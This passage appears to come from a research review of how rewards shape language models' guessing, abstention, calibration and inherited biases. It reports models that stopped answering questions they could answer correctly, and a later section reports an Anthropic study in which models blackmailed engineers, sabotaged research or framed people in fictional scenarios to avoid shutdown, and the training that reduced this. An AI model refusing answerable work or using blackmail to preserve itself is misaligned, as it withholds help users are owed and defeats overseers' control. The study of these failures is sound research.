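With the usual questions, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. Adding the note raised GPT-5-mini's false answers from 20.8% to 76.7% without changing the model's knowledge, and only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The difference in false answers between the two models therefore came almost entirely from how often each one guessed.

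The researchers also told four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) that they would earn partial credit for not answering, equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 or 9 points. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the stakes rose. But under the two larger penalties all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They declined far too few questions, probably because they overestimated how often they were right. Better incentives can't fully correct errors on questions where a model overestimates its chance of being right.

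One way to detect such answers is to ask the model twice and keep the reply only if both attempts agree. Without a stated scoring rule, this cut GPT-5's false answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

### Training with a penalty for errors

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, changed the reward in training, which changes the model itself, unlike a note in the question. Each question came with a target p, the accuracy the user wants among the answers the model chooses to give. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost p/(1 − p) points, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's chance of being right was above p. The researchers later scaled down all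 the rewards at high targets to keep training stable, which did not change this threshold.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained in the ordinary way, with no penalty for errors, so the reward had changed only when it chose to answer and had hardly affected its ability.

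Even so, 81% is short of 90%, and the model did much worse than this average on some questions. It could correctly answer only about 5% of SimpleQA questions, and it was poor at identifying which obscure facts it lacked. Its accuracy on these questions fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average.

He and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, which allows a rare comparison of the effects of size and reward within one model family. The table shows how far accuracy fell short of the target, averaged over all targets. The last column weights each benchmark equally, which gives the hardest ones more influence.

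| Model and reward | Correct when made to answer | Shortfall, all questions pooled | Shortfall, benchmarks equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, no penalty | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 15.1 points |
| 30 billion, no penalty | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 13.0 points |
| 4 billion, penalty | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| 30 billion, penalty | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 8.3 points |

Under the ordinary reward, the larger model knew more but fell short by almost as much as the smaller one. Changing the reward helped more than the extra size did on both measures. This matches the second half of the prediction, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The larger model also uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it does no more computation per token than the smaller one.

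### When a new reward changes nothing

Wu and colleagues had earlier used the same scoring rule to try to train one model for many targets, but the model behaved the same way whatever the target. According to He and colleagues, the cause was the arithmetic of the training method, so the failure doesn't show that guessing is unrelated to reward or that a single model can't learn so many attitudes to risk.

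The method has the model attempt each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the attempts decline to answer and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 0 and −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the attempts count as +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the result is the same. The division removes the size of the penalty, which is the only part of the reward that depended on the target.

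Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so this almost always happened. Removing the division made the model respond to the target, and restoring it stopped the response. So an error that persists after a change of reward may still come from the reward, if the change never affected the model's training.

### When a penalty goes too far

Penalizing errors can also make a model decline questions it could have answered correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. But *KARL* (2026) found that a fixed scheme of 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error often led models to decline every question. When every attempt at a question earns 0, training stalls because the method has no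 differences in reward to learn from.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can make a model stop answering questions it is able to answer. They trained Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, under a penalty large enough that answering everything lost points on average. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's typical probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

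The hard questions caused the collapse, because each wrong answer to one made the model less likely to answer any question, including the easy ones. In a control run that ignored the rewards from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model, tested in a single run, collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

These refusals fit neither kind of error. The model had the knowledge, and the reward favoured answering, since an answer that is right 94% of the time is worth giving under the researchers' penalty. The model had learned the wrong behaviour from a reasonable reward, like the game-playing system that went to the coin's old position.

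Che and colleagues avoided the problem by making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, and by rewarding both accuracy and honest confidence. Users can discard answers below any confidence level they choose. The share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

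### Biases that later training does not replace

Changing the reward should do less to correct an error that a model copied from human text, because the reward didn't create the error. In a related experiment, Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between two models, though this changed the examples the models imitated rather than a reward.

To measure how much of a bias was due to chance, they also trained the same model on the same data three times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Some biases were close to zero in one run and much larger in another, so a single training run is weak evidence of what caused any one bias. Averaging the runs gave steadier estimates.

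The researchers then grouped the models, either by the prediction stage they shared or by their instruction data, and measured how tightly the models in each group clustered on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by prediction stage scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The prediction stage mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score, so models that shared a prediction stage still differed a good deal. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

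*Instructed to Bias* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that training on instructions or human feedback introduces biases or strengthens existing ones. The two papers' findings can both be true, though they seem opposed. On a test of belief bias with valid arguments, the models OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03 after the prediction stage, which is almost no bias, and −0.32 and 0.50 after instruction training. The bias became visible only in later training, yet most versions of each model kept that model's direction of bias after the swap. Perhaps the prediction stage leaves a tendency that shows once the model learns to answer questions properly.

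Neither paper tests Bini and colleagues' conjecture about human feedback and attitudes to risk.

### Which lessons carry over to new situations

Developers can't reward good behaviour in every situation a model will meet, so it matters whether a change in training carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after some of the company's models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Their tests give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

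The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests after further training on different examples.

| Examples | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its values | 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| An AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | 1% |

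Thousands of examples of the right action achieved little unless they also included good reasons for it. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action, yet they did as well as the best of the others with a small fraction of the text. They also led to better behaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test may therefore show only that the model was trained on similar scenarios.

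In another experiment, training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later training on reward.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that reward probably wasn't the reason a model blackmailed someone to stay switched on, partly because misbehaviour fell during reward training even without the new documents. They think the model's safety training, mostly ordinary chats, didn't cover these situations, so the model continued the scenario as science fiction might. If so, the blackmail was closer to a copied habit than a response to a bad incentive, and examples of better conduct were a sensible remedy. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards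 cheating.

### A rewarded habit and an aim

Rewarding a behaviour makes it more common, but the model need not adopt the reward as its own goal. The model that stopped answering easy questions, for example, had learned a habit of declining and kept it while losing points. A model trying to maximise its score would have kept answering those questions.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that rewarding a small model for a certain kind of choice made its stated reasons favour that choice, even when later instructions called for the opposite. This resembles a person defending what they want, but the model may also have learned a way of writing that goes with the answer it learned.

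In Anthropic's results, at least some of the good behaviour seems to belong to a character called Claude, which the model doesn't always play. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. After training on the documents about Claude's principles, models also answered differently when asked what they believe than when asked what Claude believes.

This affects what we should expect from a more capable model. A habit may fail in an unfamiliar situation, but a model that was trying to raise its score would look for new ways to do so, and would probably get better at finding them. The SimpleQA experiment can't separate these possibilities, because its note included advice on when to guess as well as the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini may have worked out that guessing would raise its score, or it may have just followed the advice. A better test would state the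 points without the advice and use a scoring rule unlike any in training.
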